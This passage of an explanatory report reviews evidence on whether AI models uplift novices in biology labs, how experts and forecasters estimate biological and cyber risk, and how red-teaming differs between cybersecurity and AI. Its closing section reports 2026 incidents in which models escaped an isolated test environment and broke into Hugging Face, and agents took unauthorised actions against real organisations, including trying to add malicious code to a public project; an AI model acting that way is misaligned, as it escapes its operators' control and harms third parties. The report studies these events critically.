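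The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. In molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard general questions on which assisted novices beat every model. That result may not show that people and models achieve more together, because a few participants had found questions from the set posted in full online.

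The study has weaknesses that aren't apparent from its headline. Only ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without models, and some participants had tested language models before. Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were certain, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. Overconfidence matters more in a laboratory than in a quiz because a wrong answer can use up weeks, which is close to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's worry about novices.

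### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

In a laboratory trial, participants try to make something, and an instrument can check whether they succeeded. One of the first public attempts at such a trial came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, which says it contributed the technical expertise and the experimental design. Its specialists therefore decided what the test would measure, a much larger role than answering a developer's questions.

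*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an experiment with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task, which takes about three days, was to get common laboratory bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

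Such a small study can't separate a real effect from chance. If ChatGPT had made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, a random split would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the ChatGPT group had four successes. The paper reports three for the internet group, but its counts for that group, one success on each attempt, add up to two. Staff also gave hints to volunteers who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell how much the model contributed.

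The study's observations are more useful than its scores. An early version used a model that could talk and process video, but the model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Volunteers found the sound and video distracting and went back to text. With o1 that problem seemed to go away, but volunteers complained about having to search through long answers.

The Los Alamos scientists concluded that the task should be so hard that almost nobody in the control group finishes it, because otherwise the model has no room to help. They also concluded that researchers should give up on statistical significance for such studies and record in detail where people get stuck. This advice is nearly the opposite of what the published guidelines for AI trials recommend, so specialists and trial methodologists disagree about what good evidence of uplift would look like.

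### The Active Site trial

Active Site measured uplift in a randomised controlled trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, came to a laboratory near Boston for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

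The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the tasks did not combine to make a single product. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could attempt the tasks as often as they liked. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure before the trial began.

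Specialists advised on how hard the study's tasks should be, judged results and sat on a board that had to authorise publication. One board member, Kathleen Vogel, had studied the poliovirus experiment. Luca Righetti, a senior author, worked at METR, an AI safety organisation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the study and had a seat on the board, but had no authority over the study's design.

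The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The researchers tested only whether models helped, so the P value of 0.759 means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about three times in four.

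Active Site gives these success rates for the individual tasks:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, with a P value of 0.059, and people with models succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). That comparison is less reliable, since people who kept coming may differ from those who stopped.

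Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each step, except the last one in assembling DNA. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A statistical analysis that allowed for this estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. Another analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical one by about 1.4. The plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 included both a small harm and a large benefit.

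The models probably helped somewhat, mostly with getting started. The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on the main measure. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks proved much harder. They calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Los Alamos had recommended a task that hardly any unaided beginner could finish, but the Active Site trial shows that such a task may also be too hard for nearly all beginners with a model.

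By contrast, growing cells was easier than specialists had expected. They thought it would be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. This supports the claim by SecureBio's scientists that people learn basic laboratory skills quickly. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of what a mentor teaches is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

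### Recounting the failures

The low success rate in assembling DNA looked like good evidence that the obstacle was practical lab skill. Of the 77 people with AI models, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people finished the task, so it seemed that just 21% of those who knew what to do had been able to do it.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, explain that many participants had requested several materials, only some of which were right, so they judged participants by what they used in their last attempt. Of the 60 participants, 27 had chosen the wrong materials, and four more had the right materials but the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12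 of them (41%) succeeded.

Forty-eight people requested materials and did not finish. The first count attributed four of these failures to planning and 44 to laboratory work. The recount attributes 31 to planning. The other 17 people had a workable plan and still failed. Planning required only reading and computing, so a clumsy person with good advice could have done it perfectly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 often gave bad advice and coped poorly with badly written requests. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, which is a reason to expect a new trial to show more uplift.

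Most people with a workable plan still failed. If all 60 people had been given good advice, fewer than 41% might have succeeded, because those who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The researchers therefore say "as high as" 41%.

These counts also don't show how much of the bad planning the models caused. Some people may have left out information that a model needed, or ignored correct advice. The counts cover only people who had models, so the other group's plans would have to be counted in the same way to learn whether models made planning better or worse than the internet did. The two groups completed this task at nearly the same rate, so any harm from bad advice was either small or offset by help elsewhere. The recount concerns only one of three core tasks, so it can't make the trial's main result positive.

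Mak, who did the recount, had co-written SecureBio's criticism of the "tacit knowledge" barrier a month earlier, and the new finding suits that position. But the argument is based on what people wrote in their notebooks, and Hong and colleagues had themselves reported that the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. The fairest conclusion about the tacit knowledge dispute is that this task measured two barriers at once and the first analysis attributed nearly all of the difficulty to one of them.

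### What a trial can settle

Randomised trials have so far mainly given biosecurity specialists a baseline for how many beginners succeed without AI. Before the Active Site trial, they could only guess. METR, in an article on one researcher's personal lessons from the trial, calls this a major point of disagreement that the trial helped to resolve. The result surprised many specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

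The trial is less useful for ruling out effects. For the three core tasks together, the 95% interval for the effect of models ran from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The internet group's rate was 6.6%, so the upper end would be about 17%. The trial is too imprecise to show whether the true success rate with models is nearer 7% or 17%, a difference that would matter to a government concerned about rare disasters.

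By the usual formula, a trial with the same 6.6% baseline would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling. The once-in-200 standard in the published guidelines would require nearly twice as many. Instead of recruiting more people, researchers could choose easier tasks or measure more of the intermediate steps, but they would then learn less about whether anyone can finish the whole job.

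Participants also worked under different conditions from an attacker. Their work was easier in that they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain anything in secret and never had to join the tasks into one project. It was harder in that they had only 156 hours, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more.

Money is a smaller obstacle than finding skilled staff. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. A benchmark can be rerun on each new model, but that advantage shrinks if models beat it within months. The trial also took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

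The slowness of trials is harder to fix. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later, and the model was released on 17 November. The laboratory work for the Active Site trial took eight weeks, during which developers launched four new frontier models, and the paper appeared about six months after the last session. METR's answer is to run trials about every six months and use them to check whether the quicker benchmarks can be trusted in between. If a trial then revealed a problem, the developer could strengthen the safeguards on a model already in use, unless it had published the model for anyone to download and so no longer controlled it.

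METR therefore wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. This is sensible, but it means the most rigorous evidence will tend to confirm or correct a decision the developer has already made.

Another objection is that novices may be the wrong people to test. A beginner may be so far from being able to make a weapon that even a large improvement leaves them harmless, while a trained scientist who lacks one piece of knowledge may need only a little help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. Hong and colleagues suspect that experts get more out of models because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

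The objection is strong if most of the danger comes from a small number of people who are both trained and willing to do harm. It is weaker if the main worry is how many people could try, since there are far more novices than virologists. Trials of novices can inform only the second worry, and nobody has yet run a comparable public trial of trained people. OpenAI originally planned to include experts in the Los Alamos study, but the published pilot tested only beginners. According to METR, expert trials are harder because trained teams are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work could be dangerous, so it needs closer oversight.

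Active Site has said it will repeat its trial and that the method could extend to PhD students. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a second trial, so the best laboratory evidence on novices still concerns models from mid-2025.

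## Specialist judgement compared with forecasting skill

The Active Site trial counted how many novices finished a set of laboratory tasks in eight weeks. To get from that count to the chance of an epidemic, someone has to estimate how many people would want to cause one, how many of them would try, how often the police would stop them and how often a released virus would spread. Experiments cannot measure most of these quantities, so the estimates have to come from judgement, usually that of domain specialists or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts.

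Luca Righetti, later a senior author of the Active Site trial, worked through one such estimate for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), he considered epidemics caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. He supposed that AI models enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers to plan. On these assumptions, his estimate of the annual probability of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% range for the higher figure ran from 0.15%, the same as his central estimate without AI, to 13%.

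A large enough trial could provide the 10% figure, but not the share of capable people who would try to make a virus in a given year. Righetti put that share at less than one in a million, even among people with doctorates in laboratory biology. He multiplies the quantities together, so an estimate of intent that is ten times too high makes the final probability roughly ten times too high.

Benchmark scores are evidence that an AI model has an ability, but they don't measure how likely or how harmful its use would be, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues also suspect that analysts rely on judgement partly to make up for poor tests. Better tests would reduce guesswork about what AI models can do, but not about who would misuse them.

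### How expert elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting numerical estimates from specialists. Its main precedent is in nuclear safety, where serious accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a catastrophic accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) recounts that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for a later assessment of five American plants. Critics of earlier work had asked for clear rules on using expert opinion. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) describes the rules that followed, which included choosing experts with diverse opinions and training them to avoid common biases.

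This precedent comes from reactor safety, a field close to nuclear security that deals with accidents. It also transfers imperfectly, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but an attacker who meets one barrier can look for a way round it.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has adapted the method to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a version with four steps:

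1. Each specialist studies the same background material and makes an estimate alone. It consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the specialist's confidence that the truth lies between them.
2. The specialists discuss their estimates and reasons together.
3. Each specialist can then revise the estimate.
4. The organisers combine the revised estimates.

Having specialists make their estimates alone first stops the most senior person from determining everyone else's. In the discussion that follows, they can find out that someone misread the question or knows of a case the others missed. They don't have to agree. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, from 2024, the aim is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, so a wide spread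 of opinion is part of the result.

The method used to combine specialists' estimates can change the result considerably. Suppose five specialists put the annual chance of an attack at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is about 1.3%, about four times as high, almost entirely because of the 5% estimate. The median better describes typical opinion, but a government that wants to estimate expected deaths has some reason to prefer the mean, since the most worried specialist might be right.

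Estimates also depend on the choice of panel. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an early use of the method on AI. Cybersecurity specialists assumed that a given security puzzle was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, then estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with the model's help. Lorenz and Fritz compared the two panels that answered and found that their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points on a typical question, a gap that a developer who hired only one panel would have missed.

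### The 2025 forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute applied this kind of questioning to biology in 2025. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, it collected estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. That rose to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test.

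The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports similar results for the generalists. According to the summary, most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute found some of them at major workshops on AI and biosecurity, which may attract people who are already worried about the subject.

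Specialists estimated the effect of safeguards in a separate scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median specialist put the annual risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if developers kept their most advanced models off public download and protected them against attempts to get round their safeguards, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Those measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. The result is encouraging, but it is a forecast and assumes that no developer releases a comparable model for anyone to download.

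Respondents' median risk estimate was slightly lower for a scenario in which half of non-experts can make influenza virus (1.25%) than for one in which an AI model does well on a written test (1.5%), even though the first sounds far more dangerous. The gap is too small to support a strong conclusion, but it suggests that respondents couldn't distinguish finely between unfamiliar scenarios. The figures are therefore better evidence that specialists expected a severalfold increase in risk than of its exact size.

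The institute could also check one of the study's forecasts immediately. The median respondent thought models would not match the top virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the team by April 2025, earlier than either specialists or superforecasters had predicted.

### A test against a known result

The institute got a second chance to check its forecasters when Active Site asked it to survey people before the results of its trial were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists expected. The respondents predicted what share of novices would finish all three core tasks:

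| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity specialist fell between the superforecasters and the virologists, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The gap between virologists and everyone else on success with models came closest (P = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the respondents to see how stable the ranking was, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. The ranking is therefore more likely than not to be real, but there is still a considerable chance that it isn't.

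The virologists' forecasts in the table look better when judged on how much they expected models to help. The superforecasters' medians imply a gain of 8 percentage points and the virologists' a gain of 10. In relative terms, the superforecasters expected success to double, and the virologists expected it to rise by only a third. These figures compare medians, so they may not match what a typical member of each group expected. The virologists' big mistake was about novices who had only the internet. They did about as well as the superforecasters on uplift, which the trial set out to measure, and both groups expected help that the trial's main measure did not detect.

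Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the results. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The results had been a large surprise, but much of the risk in question doesn't depend on novices. The definition included accidental releases, for instance from a laboratory, and trained people could cause an outbreak without a chatbot's help.

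The respondents' median forecast would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. They expected fewer novices to succeed with models than that, with a median forecast of 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030. Newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held novices back in 2025, so these forecasts may prove too low.

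Specialists in the earlier study said that the risk would be 1.5% if a model matched the top virology team. By the time Active Site approached the institute, o3 had done so, yet the median in the new survey was back at 0.3%, even though that survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This is puzzling, but the two panels were different, so individual specialists may not have contradicted themselves. The lower figure is still a reason for caution about conditional forecasts, since people may be less alarmed by a test result when it arrives than they expected to be.

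### Whether forecasting skill beats subject knowledge

Evidence other than the medians also favours the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers and picked out the 15 most accurate people. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity specialists and none was a virologist. A plausible explanation is that good forecasters start from the fact that beginners rarely finish long, unfamiliar projects before a deadline. Virologists may instead picture each step as routine and forget how long it took them to learn it. If so, developers that ask only laboratory scientists how much a novice could do will tend to get overestimates.

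But in this one trial, nearly everybody overestimated the novices, so any group that tended to give low estimates would have looked skilled. Superforecasters do tend to give low estimates on this subject. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that in an earlier tournament they generally put catastrophic biological risk lower than the specialists did. If the novices had done unexpectedly well, the ranking might have been reversed. The institute warns against drawing definitive conclusions from a single, somewhat noisy result.

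The trial also tested knowledge that virologists may not have. They know about viruses, but the question was how untrained people manage in a laboratory without a teacher. Someone who has run a first-year practical class might have done better than either group. Virologists would be much better suited to judging whether a particular piece of advice would rescue a failing experiment, which is the kind of question developers often ask.

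The generalists have been no better than the specialists at forecasting AI. Both groups thought models would take until about 2030 to reach abilities that o3 had already shown, at least on the virology test. Across the two surveys, forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a written test and overestimated how much models would help a beginner in the lab. This is a problem for the 1.5% forecast, which relies on a strong connection between test scores and real danger.

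Accuracy about the trial also does not show who is right about outbreaks. The 15 most accurate respondents had given a median outbreak forecast of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. That difference is small given how much people disagreed, with the middle half of all forecasts running from 0.005% to 1%. This range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, though people can converge because they have learned something or simply because they have seen what others think.

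A sensible developer would use both specialists and forecasters. Specialists can say which steps an attacker would have to complete and where a novice would get stuck, and forecasters can turn that account into probabilities and challenge any that look too confident. SaferAI does something like this by having superforecasters lead the specialists' discussions. Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to review his report and give their own estimates. Their combined medians were close to his, but they could see his figures and may have stayed near them for that reason.

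### Where cybersecurity has better data

Cybersecurity estimates can at least start from losses that have occurred. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how much expected harm should trigger extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. For cybersecurity, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They applied the same method to biology but concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

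The cyber figures are rougher than they look. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, about a thirtieth of the global estimate, partly because many victims never report the crime and partly because the FBI's figure isn't global. The data also describe what crime already costs, while the amount AI adds remains a matter of judgement. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the values for AI's effect themselves, as illustrations. Jackson and colleagues point out that public records of software flaws typically don't show whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm that it was.

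Still, specialists can check an estimate against data when data exist. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tested this with a cybersecurity specialist who was reviewing twelve probabilities for them. They had secretly falsified three, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. The result is reassuring, though it comes from only one person. A biosecurity specialist would probably find it harder to spot a false figure for how many people try to make a biological weapon each year, because there is almost no record to compare it with.

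Better data also make it possible to find out later who was wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase cyber losses tenfold and losses stay flat, the error will be clear within a year or two. In biology, finding out could take a very long time. If the annual chance of a large epidemic is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance that ten years will pass without one. That chance is still 86% if the annual risk is 1.5%. A decade without a large epidemic would therefore barely help to decide between the two estimates, even though one is five times the other.

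### SaferAI's cyber models and their simulated specialists

SaferAI has built the most detailed public example of this approach in cybersecurity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state spying on its rivals. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

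In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each make 10 hacking attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raised the attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 6%, the total would be $90 million. Most of that increase would come from the extra attempts, which a benchmark of hacking skill doesn't measure.

To estimate such changes, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Even for that one scenario, each specialist had to give 50 estimates with reasons and then take part in a second round. SaferAI estimates that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills.

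For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated specialists to estimate what AI adds to the risk. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and had it make an estimate as each of them. One human specialist then checked all the resulting values for implausible ones. Human specialists had also helped to choose the scenarios and reviewed the estimates of risk without AI.

SaferAI ran the ransomware scenario with both human estimates and estimates from simulated specialists. The simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiplied, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. If the humans are right, SaferAI's results for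 the other eight scenarios are probably too low. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The simulated panel also loses much of the disagreement that makes a panel useful. Lorenz and Fritz measured this with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's cyber study.) Estimates from different profiles on the same AI model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by only 0.5 after the profiles were shown a summary of one another's views. Changing the AI model made more difference than changing the profile. In another test, they replaced the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters, and the average estimates moved by no more than 3 points. The choice between specialists and forecasters, which seemed to matter so much in the Active Site survey, made little difference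 when one AI model played both.

Lorenz and Fritz have evidence for simulated panels. Given a description of an AI agent and the results of other agents, the panels predicted its scores on cybersecurity benchmarks with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. But predicting a benchmark score is a different task from predicting crime, and that difference is the reason for consulting specialists.

A more practical advantage of a simulated panel is that an analyst can inspect it and run it again. When both panels gave strangely low figures for ransom payments, Lorenz and Fritz read the reasoning and found that most of the simulated specialists had misunderstood an ambiguous question. After they reworded it, the estimates moved close to the human ones. Human specialists also make mistakes. One member of SaferAI's panel gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the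 baseline, and reconvening nine busy people to correct such mistakes is expensive.

Jackson and colleagues worry that the assessment is circular, because the tool that estimates the danger is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A simulated specialist has also never investigated a break-in, and can't contribute anything that victims and intelligence agencies have kept out of the public record. Policymakers may trust its figures less for these reasons, even where the figures are as good as a person's. SaferAI used the tool anyway because few people know both AI and the relevant field well enough, and nine volunteers could not have produced the thousands of estimates its risk models needed.

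## Red-teaming in cybersecurity and in AI testing

SaferAI's risk models require a figure for how often attacks succeed, and one way to learn about this is to have someone attack a system, which cybersecurity professionals call red-teaming. AI developers and biosecurity specialists use the same word for work that often involves no break-in, so when a developer says that specialists "red-teamed" a model, readers can't tell what the specialists did.

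### One word for three exercises

The term "red-teaming" became popular through American military simulations during the Cold War, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, people who test the security of buildings and computer networks then adopted the term, and AI developers took it from them.

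In cybersecurity, a red team imitates a realistic attacker against a whole working system, with the owner's permission. If a bank hires one to find out whether a criminal gang could reach its payment system, the team might deceive an employee, exploit out-of-date software or do both, because a gang would use whatever was easiest. The two sides agree beforehand on a document called the rules of engagement, which is much of what distinguishes the team from a real gang. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), this document sets the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, the limits on what the team may do and the legal position. The rules can be very specific. The security firm Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* limits one kind of password test to a single attempt per account per hour.

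AI developers often use "red-teaming" more narrowly, to mean prompting a model until it produces output it shouldn't. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a red-teaming competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. For instance, they tried to make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET reports that some experts saw this as closer to stress-testing software than to attacking it. The competition also left out attacks such as stealing the model. Google's published approach to red-teaming already included such attacks, so not all developers used the term in the narrow sense.

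In biology, a specialist questions a model about her own subject and judges whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. Nuclear specialists do much the same, usually for a government and in secret. The specialist may play a malicious novice, but she tests only the model, not the suppliers, police and laboratory difficulties a real novice would face. Her result is also harder to check than that of a bank's red team, which can show that it reached the payment system, because nobody will build the weapon to test a virologist's opinion.

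### The argument for a single discipline

Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming and that the two should merge. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A red team's defining task is to imitate an attacker.
2. Attackers take the easiest way into a system and don't care whether it runs through an AI model or through ordinary software.
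3. Most AI systems, including chatbots and self-driving cars, consist of models inside many layers of ordinary software.
4. So a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, fails to imitate an attacker.
5. Cybersecurity already has procedures, tools and institutions for testing whole systems, and it has adapted before, to the internet, cloud computing and connected devices. Extending all this to AI would be quicker and cheaper than starting again.
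6. So AI red-teaming should become part of cyber red-teaming.

An earlier review of published work shows how far apart cybersecurity and AI red-teamers are. None of the 69 papers it covered on cyber red-teaming described an attack on an AI component. None of the 99 on AI red-teaming described a stage for agreeing on the terms of a test beforehand, or a scan of the surrounding system for weaknesses. However, firms rarely publish the work they do for clients, so the separation may be smaller in practice than in the literature.

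Opponents of a merger say that AI and ordinary software are different in kind. Some of them want separate centres for handling reports of AI flaws, and worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a technology still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities are of the same kind even if the systems are not. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which describes at length how AI vulnerabilities differ from others. They argue more convincingly that safe components can become unsafe in combination, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure components, so someone has to test the combination whatever the components are.

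Steps 1 to 4 are convincing wherever there is an attacker, and they show that the two kinds of team should work together. The case for merging the teams also depends on step 5, and so on how well cybersecurity's procedures suit AI models.

### How well the procedures fit

A tester can usually get into a misconfigured server every time, so one demonstration is enough to show the flaw, but a model may refuse a request many times and then comply. If it misbehaves in one run out of 100, a team that makes 50 attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A clean result therefore means less than it would for ordinary software, and one failed attack after a repair doesn't show that the repair worked. Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised tests and special methods for rare failures. A security team could learn these, so variation between runs is a fairly weak reason to keep the fields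 apart, though it is a reason to retrain the team.

A bigger difficulty is that some harms involve no attacker. Cybersecurity traditionally protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. A chatbot may make a distressed user's condition worse without compromising any of these, and the user is not an attacker. Sinha and colleagues still include such harms, and advise red teams to consult psychologists about them, or chemists and virologists about weapons. But steps 1 and 2 of the argument assume an attacker, so the argument is no reason for a cyber red team to lead this work. It seems simpler to call it another kind of testing, which is close to CSET's view that red-teaming is only one phase of a broader process.

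Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair than flaws in conventional software, which programmers can often fix with a small change to the code. Researchers have known for more than a decade that attackers can alter images so that AI systems misclassify them, but have made little progress on a general fix. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot withdraw the flawed copies, which makes it harder to decide when to publish a flaw. Some cybersecurity flaws also lack a complete fix. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and the internet still relies on an insecure system for routing traffic. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make others harder to carry out and add further layers of defence. The same approach makes sense for AI models, although a larger share of their flaws will need it.

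### What each side finds lacking

Security professionals complain mainly that AI testing often doesn't specify an attacker. Sinha and colleagues cite criticism of research on "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Some of this research measures how often a jailbreak works but not whether an attacker could have found the same material with a web search. Biosecurity specialists make this comparison in their own work on uplift. Critics also say that AI testers often ignore the usual customs for reporting flaws, and that developers' usage policies often don't protect well-meaning testers. AI teams could borrow cybersecurity's formal agreements and its well-maintained shared tools.

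AI testers have the opposite worry, that people trained to look for intruders will miss what a model does to an ordinary user. Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations for Microsoft's AI Red Team and studied cognitive neuroscience, says in Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that part of the job is thinking outside "a traditional cybersecurity box". Security teams could learn from people like her how models fail and how to provoke those failures. She also acknowledges the limits of red-teaming, comparing her team to an indicator light, which warns of a problem but doesn't measure or repair it.

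Cybersecurity has strong procedures, such as rules on who may attack what and who hears about the result, but is weaker at measuring effects. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in the same podcast that "metrics about what works are very, very hard to come by". When a board asks how much a new defence will reduce its risk, the security chief often can't say. Martin also warns against assessments that become box-ticking. A developer that wants to know how much a model helps an attacker would learn more from a controlled trial like those in biology.

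### Two tests that reached real targets

In July 2026 two tests of AI models' hacking ability went beyond their intended targets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, including an attempt, rejected by a human maintainer, to add malicious code to a public software project.

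Both organisations had turned off safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. Such tests are meant to show how much a malicious user could achieve, but neither case involved a malicious user. The models had acted outside their operators' control, a small example of what AI safety researchers worry about.

Cybersecurity's most basic rule is that testers attack only what the owner has agreed to let them attack. Neither Hugging Face nor the software project had agreed to this, so both tests broke the rule. In the blog post *Incident Report*, software developer Willison (2026) says AISI "accidentally attacked other companies". This wording puts the responsibility on the people running the test, as security professionals would if a human team's software had done the damage.

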